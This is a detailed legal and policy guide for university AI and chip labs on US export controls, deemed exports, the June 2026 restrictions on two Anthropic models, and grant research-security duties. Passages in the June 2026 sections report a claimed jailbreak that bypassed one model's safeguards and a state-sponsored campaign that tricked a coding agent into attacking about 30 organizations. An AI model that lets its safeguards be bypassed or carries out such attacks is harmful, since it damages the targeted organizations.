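If the chart or the text requires a licence, an exception may still remove the need to apply for one. One exception allows releases of some technology to nationals of many friendly countries, including India but not China, if the recipients first promise in writing not to pass it on. BIS can also rule out exceptions for particular technologies, as it did with most exceptions for the quantum and chip items it added in 2024.

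The university can then apply for a licence, describing the technology, the person's background and how it will limit access. A licence often comes with conditions. It covers only the person it names, so it does not let that person share the material with a foreign colleague.

The alternative is to restrict access, usually by giving the controlled part of the project to people who do not need a licence. This works well for a single confidential document but badly when that document is central to a student's dissertation, because the student may be unable to discuss the main subject with their supervisor.

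### How long licences take

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in calendar year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Processing took an average of 62 days, up from 60 in 2024. The agency called this expeditious and said a 43-day government shutdown had slowed reviews.

A July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compared the 2025 average with 38 days in 2023 and accused the agency's leadership of letting work come to a halt. The two sets of figures are consistent and together show that almost all of the increase happened in 2024, before the present leadership took over. But the average covers only completed applications, and the letter cited reports that BIS was holding some routine ones indefinitely, despite a 90-day limit for resolving them or referring them to the president. If those reports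 are right, the real wait is longer than 62 days.

Part of the delay comes from the number of agencies involved. BIS can refer an application to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go to an interagency committee and then, if necessary, to a more senior one. Technology exporters surveyed for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a study by the think tank CSIS, reported waits far longer than the official 2023 average, but the sample leaned toward semiconductor exports, which are among the most sensitive.

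BIS decided about 24,000 applications for China in fiscal years 2018 through 2022 and approved 17,801, or roughly three quarters, according to *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott, 2024). The auditors examined a sample of 76 approvals and found none that broke the regulations. The approval rate is a poor guide to decisions on chip technology now, because the data end just before the October 2022 chip rules.

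All these figures combine deemed exports with ordinary shipments, and the headline totals do not show the researchers' nationalities, so a university cannot use them to predict how long a Chinese student's application will take. It would be sensible to allow at least a semester and to start the student on other work in the meantime.

### Ordinary machine learning and chip research

Most machine learning code that is subject to the EAR is EAR99. The control list has no general entry for neural networks or training methods, so a lab can usually show a foreign member even its private code without a licence. The main exceptions are code with listed encryption functions, code for designing or making listed hardware, and code for military items.

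BIS can add to these by placing an unlisted item in a temporary category, 0Y521, while it decides on a permanent classification. In January 2020 it did this for certain software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite and aerial images. A temporary entry expires after a year unless BIS extends it, so a lab doing such work needs to check the current list. BIS can also act by letter, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

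Chip research is much more exposed to export controls because the list covers many kinds of technology for designing and making chips. A group that designs its own AI accelerator and publishes the design can rely on the exclusion for its results. But the group may need a manufacturer's confidential process data to have the chip made, and the exclusion does not cover that data.

Even so, the best-known AI chip controls do not apply to foreign researchers in the United States. Since October 2022, BIS has required licences to send certain advanced chips, and the technology behind them, to China. eCFR's *Regional stability*, current to June 8, 2026, states that these licence requirements "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports." A Chinese engineer in California could therefore help design a chip that the employer could not ship to Shanghai without a licence. BIS revised its chip controls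 in November 2026, so a university should confirm that the exemption still applies before relying on it.

The exemption covers only the release inside the country. If the engineer emails the design to a colleague in Shanghai, or takes it there on a laptop, that is an ordinary export and needs a licence. The exemption also covers only those controls, so other list entries for the same technology may still require a licence for a Chinese national, as they do for technology behind some radiation-hardened chips and very fast data converters.

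BIS officials told the inspector general's office that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese nationals working in the country would unlawfully pass technology home. They also argued that companies have their own reasons to guard their secrets. When BIS asked for public comment, most respondents supported the exemption and warned that licensing would hurt recruitment, remove experienced staff and disrupt projects.

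Scott objected that BIS relied on companies' internal safeguards without any program to check that they worked, but did not challenge the exemption itself. The public comments did not settle this, because BIS had not asked whether it should have a plan to reduce the risk. BIS eventually agreed with the recommendation to do more and said it was planning outreach to the companies involved.

The argument about companies' incentives is weaker for universities, because a professor who shares a supplier's document too freely may lose little beyond the supplier's goodwill, whereas a chip maker loses money if its designs leak. But a university has far fewer such documents, and it mostly gets them from companies that can refuse to send more. A company's contract may therefore protect its chip secrets on campus better than the export rules do.

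### The September 2024 rule

BIS took a different approach in September 2024, when it added controls on quantum computing items, some chipmaking items and certain metal 3D printers. The controls include a separate code, 3E905, for the technology to develop or produce gate-all-around transistors. Manufacturers use these transistors in their most advanced chips. The gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel the current flows through.

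For most of the new technology, foreign researchers in the United States need a licence only if they are from countries in groups D:1 or D:5, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications for nationals of those countries with a presumption of denial. Without exceptions, the rule would have forced many labs and companies to remove people from projects they were already working on.

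The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) avoided this in several ways:

- Most foreign employees and contractors who already had access could keep it without a licence, including access to later versions of the same technology.
- For gate-all-around technology, existing staff from the D:1 and D:5 countries could continue under a general licence, which is a standing permission that needs no application.
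- For quantum technology, a general licence covered people from those countries whether they were already on staff or joined later.

Organizations that use either general licence must report to BIS every year. For quantum technology, the report contains roughly what a licence application would, and the organization must also tell BIS within 30 days when a foreign person's employment ends. BIS can then require a licence for anyone whose access concerns it. *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing*, a client alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, names academic institutions among those that should watch the deadlines.

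The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave quantum computing the more generous terms because the field depends heavily on foreign researchers. BIS said that more than half of US degrees related to quantum information go to temporary residents, and judged that requiring licences for people from the D:1 and D:5 countries would be "devastating" to progress. It also asked the public what would happen if it later withdrew the general licence, so these terms may not last.

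If the government ever controls frontier AI training methods, the quantum rule would be a better model for universities than the gate-all-around rule, which protects existing staff. Doctoral students leave after about five years, whereas a company may keep an engineer for 15, so that protection would run out quickly on campus. Each new Chinese student would need a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. Protection limited to employees and contractors could also exclude a student on a fellowship, who may be neither.

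The control on model weights that BIS removed in November 2026 had a similar gap. It exempted deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of organizations based in approved countries. That exemption might have covered a postdoc on a long contract but probably not a visiting student.

Reporting would give the government a list of who has access to sensitive work and where, which it now lacks. It would not stop a determined person from taking that work home. The university would have to do almost as much paperwork as licensing requires, but the student could start at once instead of waiting for an answer.

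### The Roth case and university settlements

The best-known criminal case over foreign students' access to research came under the military rules. J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of drones. A local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, held the contract and paid the university for part of the work. Roth let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with controlled technical data. He also took project material on a trip to China.

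The university's export control officer had warned Professor Roth about the rules. In 2008, a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 violations of the Arms Export Control Act, and the judge sentenced Roth to four years in prison. The federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Roth* (2011), holding that prosecutors had to show that Roth knew the conduct was unlawful, but not that Roth knew the data was on the Munitions List.

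The warning made it much harder for Roth to claim he had made an innocent mistake. A professor who misclassifies a file in good faith is in a very different position, though the university may still face a civil penalty. The fact that the students were doing ordinary graduate work didn't help Roth either, because the data was already controlled under the contract when they saw it.

Two Commerce Department settlements with universities concerned goods sent abroad. Princeton reported its own 37 unlicensed shipments of animal pathogen samples to overseas research institutions and agreed in 2021 to pay $54,000. In 2013 the University of Massachusetts Lowell accepted a suspended $100,000 penalty for sending an atmospheric sensing device and related equipment to Pakistan's space agency. The equipment was only EAR99, but the agency was on the Entity List, the department's list of foreign parties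 that face special licence requirements. An AI lab could make the same mistake by sending an ordinary computer to a listed partner.

These small penalties do not show that universities rarely break the deemed export rule, because a conversation leaves no customs record and the government has not looked hard for violations. Scott recounts that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, recommended in 2002 that Commerce monitor compliance with the conditions in deemed export licences. Nine years later the office found that Commerce still had no monitoring program. In 2022 it found that BIS had not fully assessed the risk of unauthorized transfers at universities. A BIS official later said that the agency had carried out all but one of the recommendations from the 2002 and 2022 reports, but the inspector general's staff did not verify this.

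### The student, the postdoc and the permanent resident

In the example lab, the **permanent resident** born in Iran is not a foreign person under the EAR or the ITAR, so no release inside the lab needs a licence because of them. Keeping them off a project because of their birthplace would not improve export compliance and could violate employment discrimination law.

The **Chinese doctoral student** may see the lab's own code, checkpoints and unpublished results while the exclusion covers them. The company's weights are subject to the EAR but probably EAR99, so the student needs no licence for them unless BIS has sent the company a letter about that model. The university should also check the student's name against the restricted-party lists, because anyone on them can need a licence even for EAR99 material.

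Suppose the lab wants to make its training method run faster and a chip maker offers confidential design documents. If only the October 2022 controls apply to the documents, the student could read them under the June 2026 text. If the documents describe how to make gate-all-around transistors, the student would need a licence and would probably not get one, unless the student was already employed with access in September 2024.

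The **Indian postdoc** counts as Indian under the EAR unless they have since acquired another citizenship or permanent residency. India is not in group D:1 or D:5, so the postdoc could read the gate-all-around documents without a licence. If the university petitions for a work visa such as an H-1B for the postdoc, it must certify whether the job requires a deemed export licence.

The difference would be greater if the Defense Department added a project with Munitions List data. The State Department would almost certainly refuse the student. Its exemption for some full-time university employees might cover the postdoc but would not cover a doctoral student.

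| Material | Chinese doctoral student | Indian postdoc | Permanent resident born in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own unpublished results, covered by the exclusion | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Company weights, if EAR99 and no BIS letter applies | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| AI chip technology under the October 2022 controls only | No licence under the June 2026 text | No licence under the June 2026 text | No licence |
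| Gate-all-around technology (3E905), new to the lab | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No licence | No licence |
| Munitions List technical data | Licence, which the State Department would probably deny | Licence, unless the employee exemption applies | No licence |

Under the control list alone, the lab could accept the company's weights and let all three people work with them. It should be more careful with the chip documents, because if the professor accepts them for the whole group, the student may have to leave meetings about the lab's main project. If one permanent resident instead reads them and reports only which settings run fastest, the student can probably stay, as long as those settings do not reveal controlled technology.

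## Using AI models that the government may restrict

The Commerce Department can also restrict an AI model itself, and has tried to twice. In January 2025 it issued a rule on model weights that it never enforced. In June 2026 it sent the AI company Anthropic a private letter, and Anthropic switched off two models for all customers worldwide the same day.

Both restrictions have ended, but the department has kept open the option of reimposing the second.

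### The 2025 control on model weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as additions. The entry applied only to closed weights, which are weights the developer has not published.

The rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Organizations based in the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Canada, could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met specified security standards (BIS, 2025). Fine-tuning or compressing a controlled model abroad did not remove the controls.

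Few universities could train a model that large. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at 15,832 TPP. At 16 bits, that is about 10^15 operations a second.

If a training run uses 40 percent of that speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or roughly eight years, to reach 10^26 operations. To finish in 90 days, a lab would need about 32,000 H100s.

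The example lab's mid-sized model would be far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens would therefore take about 8 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The entry could have affected such a lab only through weights that a company lent it.

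On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive." A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule, which had stayed in the regulations, was still legally in effect. GAO also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce had argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion.

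A university holding such model weights was relying on a press release until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed the entry. Holland & Knight describes a companion provision on foreign-made models, which BIS removed at the same time.

### The June 2026 letters

Commerce often uses "is-informed" letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Typically, such a letter bars a chip supplier from selling to a named Chinese customer without a licence, and a public rule often follows, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. Before June 2026, the department was not known to have used such a letter for an AI model.

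Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable had safeguards for general use. Anthropic lifted some of them for Mythos, which went to a limited group.

On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign persons inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its other models available.

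An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, bypassing the model's safeguards. Officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. They wanted the model locked down until the government strengthened its defenses, which the official thought could take a few weeks.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. Anthropic understood the concern to be about Fable, and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through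 a transparent process set out in statute.

On June 26 Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return on July 1.

Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that, as conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic did not meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

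### The dispute over authority

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a particular person that they need a licence for an item already subject to the EAR. BIS can do this when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

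The department's position is weakest on remote access. Someone who uses Fable sends text to a data center and gets text back, without receiving the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June.

Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks that power now. The bill does not prove this, since Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt. WilmerHale noted that BIS's support for the bill also suggests that it lacks the power. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

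It is also unclear whether a model is "technology" under the EAR, because Lutnick's letter did not identify any other item whose development, production or use required the models. The definition mentions "models," but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and did not refer to AI models.

The letter's scope was hard to reconcile with its second ground, a provision about military intelligence in a short list of countries. The letter imposed a licence requirement for every foreign person, including a Canadian software developer in Toronto.

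Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter at a House hearing reported in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that assesses such risks. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said they did not have to. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

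A better argument for the government is that people can do damage with a model they never possess. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Because the attackers did not need to steal the model's weights, controls that cover only copies of a model would miss this kind of misuse.

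That supports some control over access, but not necessarily one based on nationality. A nationality rule can miss a foreign spy who uses an American's account, and it cuts off foreign doctoral students in the United States who have done nothing suspicious. Blocking one company's models may also gain less time than officials hope. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, on a simulated corporate network. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

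No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a California company with developers in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Sawicki reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) that the company dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the controls. So neither the government nor the next recipient of such a letter will have a ruling to rely on.

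### Whether the exclusion would have protected a lab

The fundamental research exclusion would not have kept Fable 5 available to a foreign student, because the model was an input that Anthropic supplied.

The results are less restricted than the model itself. Suppose the professor, an American, had put 5,000 test questions to the model before the shutdown and saved the answers. The Chinese student could not have entered the questions but may read the answers, on the ordinary reading of section 734.8, because the dataset arose during the research and the lab is free to publish it.

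The Harvard Law Review essay on the episode asks whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreign person's prompt. If the reply itself carries the controlled technology, reading a saved reply looks much like receiving a new one. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, in which BIS was worried about what the models could produce for an attacker. On that reading, a lab would have had more reason for caution if its saved replies contained working exploit code than if they contained grammar tests.

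Unlike the ordinary deemed export rules, the letter did not distinguish between countries, so the Indian postdoc and the Chinese student would both have needed a licence.

The permanent resident, who is not a foreign person under the EAR, should have kept access. But Anthropic's public statement referred to "any foreign national," which in everyday English includes permanent residents. A university that relied on the statement could have excluded someone the law did not cover. Universities had little else to rely on for four days, until Bloomberg published the letter on June 16.

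Indirect use would have been harder to police. Greenberg Traurig warned customers to check not only individual log-ins but also any internal tool or automated agent that sends requests to the model. In a university lab, a student might start an evaluation script that uses the professor's account, or use a code editor that switches to the newest model by default. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, and it is unclear whether a customer who passed access on would have broken the rules, but a cautious export control office would have assumed that they had.

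The June 26 exemption would probably not have helped. Anthropic described the approved organizations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Even at an approved organization, a student on a fellowship may not have been covered, because the wording quoted by Tech Policy Press refers to foreign employees and the student may not count as an employee.

Storing the model's weights on the lab's own servers would have been a more serious problem than using a hosted model. Handing over a copy of the weights is much closer to an ordinary export than answering a prompt is, so the objection about remote access would not apply. The company also could not solve the problem by switching off a service. The university itself would have to block the student's and the postdoc's access to the files that evening and be able to show that it had done so.

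Open models are much safer from this kind of letter because Section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. The same reasoning applies to the lab's own model as long as the lab is free to release it and plans to. Protection is less certain under the statute that Lutnick also cited, because Commerce could try to write a new control under it.

| What the lab uses | Ordinary EAR treatment, early December 2026 | Under a letter worded like the one of June 12 |
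|---|---|---|
| A company's model, through an account | No licence, if BIS follows its older advice on remote access | Licence needed for the student and the postdoc |
| A company's weights, on the lab's servers | Subject to the EAR but probably EAR99, so no licence for either | Licence needed for both |
| Open weights that anyone may download and share | Outside the EAR | Outside section 744.22(b) |
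| The lab's own model, for open release | Outside the EAR, on the better reading | Outside section 744.22(b), on the same reading |

### The November 2026 rule and campus clusters

The BIS rule that removed the control on model weights also addresses remote access to chips, but not to models. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips had been renting time on them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

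Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability that this is the case. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are enough to cross the threshold.

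BIS adds up what the covered companies receive at one site or across linked sites. Centers already above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case.

BIS has stopped controlling the weights of very large models and now wants to know who is renting a few hundred chips. The threshold is much lower than the 10^26 operations in the 2025 rule. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform that many operations. In 90 days they could perform about 2.4 × 10^24, enough to train the 7-billion-weight model described above about 28 times.

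The rule does not cover a cluster on a US campus. According to an analysis in National Law Review, chips installed in the United States have not left the country, and the EAR use "transfer (in-country)" only for changes within a foreign country. The rule also counts only customers that are companies. A university with 1,000 H100s, which total nearly 16 million TPP, can give its Chinese doctoral student an account without triggering section 744.24. Foreign log-ins to academic computers raise separate questions.

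By the same logic, a Chinese company renting time in a Virginia data center is also outside the rule. If the aim is to limit how much computing power such companies get, that is a large gap, and BIS or Congress may try to close it. A university that sells spare capacity to outside companies should watch for a change.

A university with a campus abroad now has more to check, because the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. WilmerHale note an exception for recipients based in the United States if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A branch campus in Singapore could probably buy its servers under that exception. But if it later rented most of a large cluster to a Chinese company, it could need a licence for chips it already had. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that a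 change in how a foreign data centre uses installed chips can trigger the licence requirement.

The November rule raises the same question about authority as the June letter, because Congress still has not passed the remote access bill. BIS has a stronger case here in that the rule attaches to exported physical chips, which it clearly has power to regulate, but its case for licensing their rental is weaker. BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a covered Chinese company was a foreign data center's main user, a claim that surprised many in the industry. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

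### Preparing for another restriction

Law firms' summaries of the November rule, including Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), describe the removal of the controls on model weights and mention no replacement. An is-informed letter could still restrict a particular model. BIS does not publish these letters, so a university cannot tell from the regulations whether one applies and has to ask the company.

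More controls are likely, as Kessler told the House committee to expect further rules on the release of frontier models. For now the government relies on a June 2 executive order that created a voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with it up to 30 days before release. Kessler added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. On June 26 a second developer limited a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request, apparently without any letter.

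Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical limits for the models that concern it, using the temporary 0Y521 category. Universities should prefer this because an export control office can compare a model with a published limit before a project starts, whereas a lab may learn of a restriction imposed by private letter from an error message in the middle of an experiment.

A lab can take fairly easy precautions to limit the disruption if the government restricts a model it uses. Its agreement with the model's provider should require prompt notice of any government restriction. Each lab member should have a separate account, so that the university can suspend individual members' access without stopping the whole project.

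The lab should also repeat its main experiments on an open model. The June shutdown lasted about two and a half weeks, a delay most projects could absorb, but Commerce set no end date when the shutdown began. A student whose dissertation depends on one company's model could lose access in an afternoon, with no way of knowing when it will return.

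## Applying for the grant: disclosure, training and certification

A lab that plans to publish everything may never need an export licence, but its professor still has to tell the funding agency who else supports the work. The professor signs statements about money, positions and training. The university confirms that its professors have signed and makes further promises about itself.

### Where each duty comes from

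Congress and the White House created most of these duties between 2021 and 2024. Section 223 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 requires anyone applying for funding from a federal research agency to disclose their funding sources, and requires universities to tell their faculty about this rule. In January 2021, President Trump signed NSPM-33, which directed agencies to protect the research they fund from foreign interference. White House guidance a year later tried to make the agencies' disclosure rules more consistent. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 added certification requirements on foreign talent programs and training.

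The table draws mainly on the inventory kept by AAU.

| Duty | Who has it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose outside support and positions | Researcher | Section 223; NSPM-33 and the 2022 guidance |
| Disclose foreign talent programs and stay out of malign ones | Researcher | CHIPS Act, sections 10631 and 10632 |
| Complete research security training | Researcher; the university also certifies it | CHIPS Act, section 10634 |
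| Teach students and staff about security threats and export controls | University with NSF money | CHIPS Act, section 10337 |
| Report support of $50,000 or more from countries of concern | University with NSF money | CHIPS Act, section 10339B |
| Report foreign gifts and contracts of $250,000 or more | University | Higher Education Act, section 117 |
| Run a research security program | University with over $50 million a year in federal research money | NSPM-33, the 2022 guidance and the July 2024 White House guidelines |

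A president could withdraw NSPM-33, and the research security program would probably end too, but only Congress can repeal the certification requirements on talent programs and training.

### Positions and outside support

The researcher fills in two standard forms. The biographical sketch lists positions, including unpaid ones at foreign universities. The current and pending support form covers all of the person's research, including work unrelated to the proposal. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) told agencies in February 2024 to use common versions of both forms. Two years later, AAU counted six agencies that did: NSF, the Defense, Energy and Agriculture departments, NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

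Section 223 defines support as any resource that someone provides for a researcher's work, from home or abroad, through the university or directly, and with or without a cash value. Lab space, equipment, staff and students count if they directly support the research and require a commitment of the researcher's time. Professors tend to think of support as grants, so they are more likely to forget a borrowed machine or a visiting student with a foreign stipend.

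Under the U.S. Code, the talent program and training certificates apply to people who contribute substantively to a project and whom the agency has designated. NSF designates "senior/key" personnel. Doctoral students usually aren't in that group, so the Chinese student in the example lab would sign neither certificate unless the proposal names the student as senior/key personnel.

Since December 2, 2025, NSF has required universities and applicants to keep the contracts for any foreign appointment, foreign job, talent program or other reported support, according to NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025). The agency can ask for copies, and it may use analytical tools to look for information that applicants left out.

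### The talent program certificate

All senior personnel must certify that they take no part in any malign foreign talent recruitment program. The best-known target is China's Thousand Talents Program, which recruits scientists working abroad. The definition in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* covers much more than that program and has two parts. The University of Tennessee's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program* stresses that an arrangement must meet both to count as malign.

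The first part concerns what the researcher gets and gives. The benefit can be cash, research funding, free foreign travel, an honorific title, career advancement or a promise of future pay, according to the text in UNC-Chapel Hill's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program* (2024). It can come from a foreign government at any level, or from an entity based in, funded by or affiliated with a foreign country. In exchange, at least one of these must apply to the researcher:

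- they transfer intellectual property, data or other nonpublic information without authorization;
- they must recruit researchers or trainees into the program;
- they set up a lab or company, or take a job or appointment, in breach of a federal award's terms;
- they cannot end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances;
- the work limits their capacity to carry out a federal award, or substantially duplicates it;
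- they must win funding from the foreign government, with the foreign organization as recipient;
- they must leave their US university or funding agency out of acknowledgments, contrary to its rules;
- they must hide the arrangement from the university or the agency;
- they have a conflict of interest or commitment that breaches a federal award's terms.

Under the second part, the sponsor must be a country of concern, an entity based in one, or a university or talent program on the Defense Department's Section 1286 lists, according to Columbia University's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs (FTRPs), Malign FTRPs & Risk Factors*. The lists cover foreign institutions and programs that the department links to improper technology transfer.

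Suppose a Beijing institute pays for a professor's flight to a workshop and asks only for a talk. The institute meets the second part of the definition, but the arrangement does not meet the first, so the professor can sign. Officials sometimes describe the ban more broadly. NSF's chief of research security told a House subcommittee that malign programs "include any program in a country of concern" (Keiser 2025, *Research Security*). The statute is narrower, but a professor who relies on the difference should keep the invitation and any contract.

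A researcher may still have to report a talent program that fails the two-part test. The text posted by CustomsMobile directs agencies to require disclosure of any foreign talent program contract, but it bars awards only when someone on the project is in a malign program.

Congress also protected ordinary collaboration. Under section 10632, an agency's policy may not stop researchers from:

- giving scholarly talks, or publishing scientific information that the law does not otherwise control;
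- joining conferences, exchanges and research projects that involve open and reciprocal exchange;
- advising foreign students, or writing recommendations at their request.

Agencies can approve other activities. The University of Arkansas' *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* lists prizes such as the Nobel, as well as sabbaticals, visiting scholar posts and doctoral study that do not conflict with the agency's interests.

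The protection does not apply to activities funded, organized or managed by a university or talent program on the Section 1286 lists, according to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. Giving a talk at a listed university does not by itself make someone a party to a malign program, because the two-part test still applies, but an agency can prohibit the talk.

NSF collects the certificate with every proposal. Principal investigators and co-investigators on awards made since May 20, 2024, must renew it each year, and NSF plans to extend this requirement to all senior personnel. The statute does not require the certificate for awards that researchers received or applied for before their agency had a policy (FindLaw, *Malign foreign talent recruitment program prohibition*, 2024).

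### Training within 12 months

Under section 10634, senior personnel must complete research security training in the 12 months before the university submits the proposal. NSF accepts any course that covers cybersecurity, international collaboration, foreign interference, use of funds, disclosure, and conflicts of interest and commitment. Most people can take a condensed online module from the SECURE Center, which NSF set up to help universities with research security. NSF, NIH and the Defense, Energy and Agriculture departments recognize the module.

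The agencies differ on who needs the training. The Energy Department requires it for principal investigators, co-investigators and project managers, while the Agriculture Department requires it for everyone the university employs on the award. NASA includes other investigators if they will spend at least 10 percent of their time on the project.

Sponsors' training requirements also started at different times, so a professor with several sponsors can have several deadlines. The University of Rochester (2026) decided to require the course every year from January 2027, whether or not a faculty member has a proposal due. Some people will retake it earlier than they need to, but this is easier than checking each proposal date against a certificate. The University of Pittsburgh (2026) warns researchers not to certify the training until they have finished it, because a false certification can lead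 to civil or criminal liability.

Students and postdocs get their training under a different requirement, section 10337. A university with NSF money must have a plan to teach the responsible conduct of research to everyone the grant supports, including undergraduates. The plan must now cover security threats, export controls and disclosure rules. The doctoral student in the example lab may therefore learn the rules without signing a certificate about them.

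### What the university certifies and runs

When the university submits an NSF proposal, its authorized representative certifies on the cover sheet that the senior personnel have taken the training, and that they know about the talent program certificate and have complied with it. NSF's *Important Notice No. 149*, a set of questions and answers, shows where each statement goes. The representative also certifies that the university has no agreement with a Confucius Institute, a language and culture center funded by the Chinese government, unless NSF has granted a waiver. The representative cannot know every professor's affairs, so the reliability of the certificate depends on the records that support it.

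The research security program is a larger undertaking. The guidelines from OSTP (2024) require covered universities to certify that they operate one, with four elements:

- cybersecurity;
- foreign travel security, with periodic training and a system for reporting trips;
- research security training;
- export control training.

**The certification for these programs is still pending.** In February 2026, AAU was waiting for agencies to implement it and for the final cybersecurity and travel guidelines. No agency appears to have begun enforcing it since. NIH had announced a January 2026 start but rescinded the notice in September 2025, according to the *Quick Reference Table of Current & Upcoming Federal Research Security Requirements* (2025) from COGR, an association of research universities.

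OSTP gave agencies six months to submit plans and up to six more to put new policies into effect. Universities then have at most 18 months to comply. If every agency had used all its time, the last deadline would have been January 2027. But each agency sets its own start date, so BakerHostetler's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* advises universities not to plan around July 2026, a date that many memos repeat. SRAI (2024), a society of research administrators, also pointed out in a training session that the guidelines contain no wording for the certificate, so universities cannot yet judge what they will be liable for if they sign it.

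NSF is working on **a single certificate** that every agency would accept. In October 2024 it convened 14 departments and agencies to draft an agreement, which Keiser expected early in 2026. They do not appear to have reached one by early December. A single certificate would spare universities much duplicate paperwork, but a wrong one would affect every federal sponsor at once.

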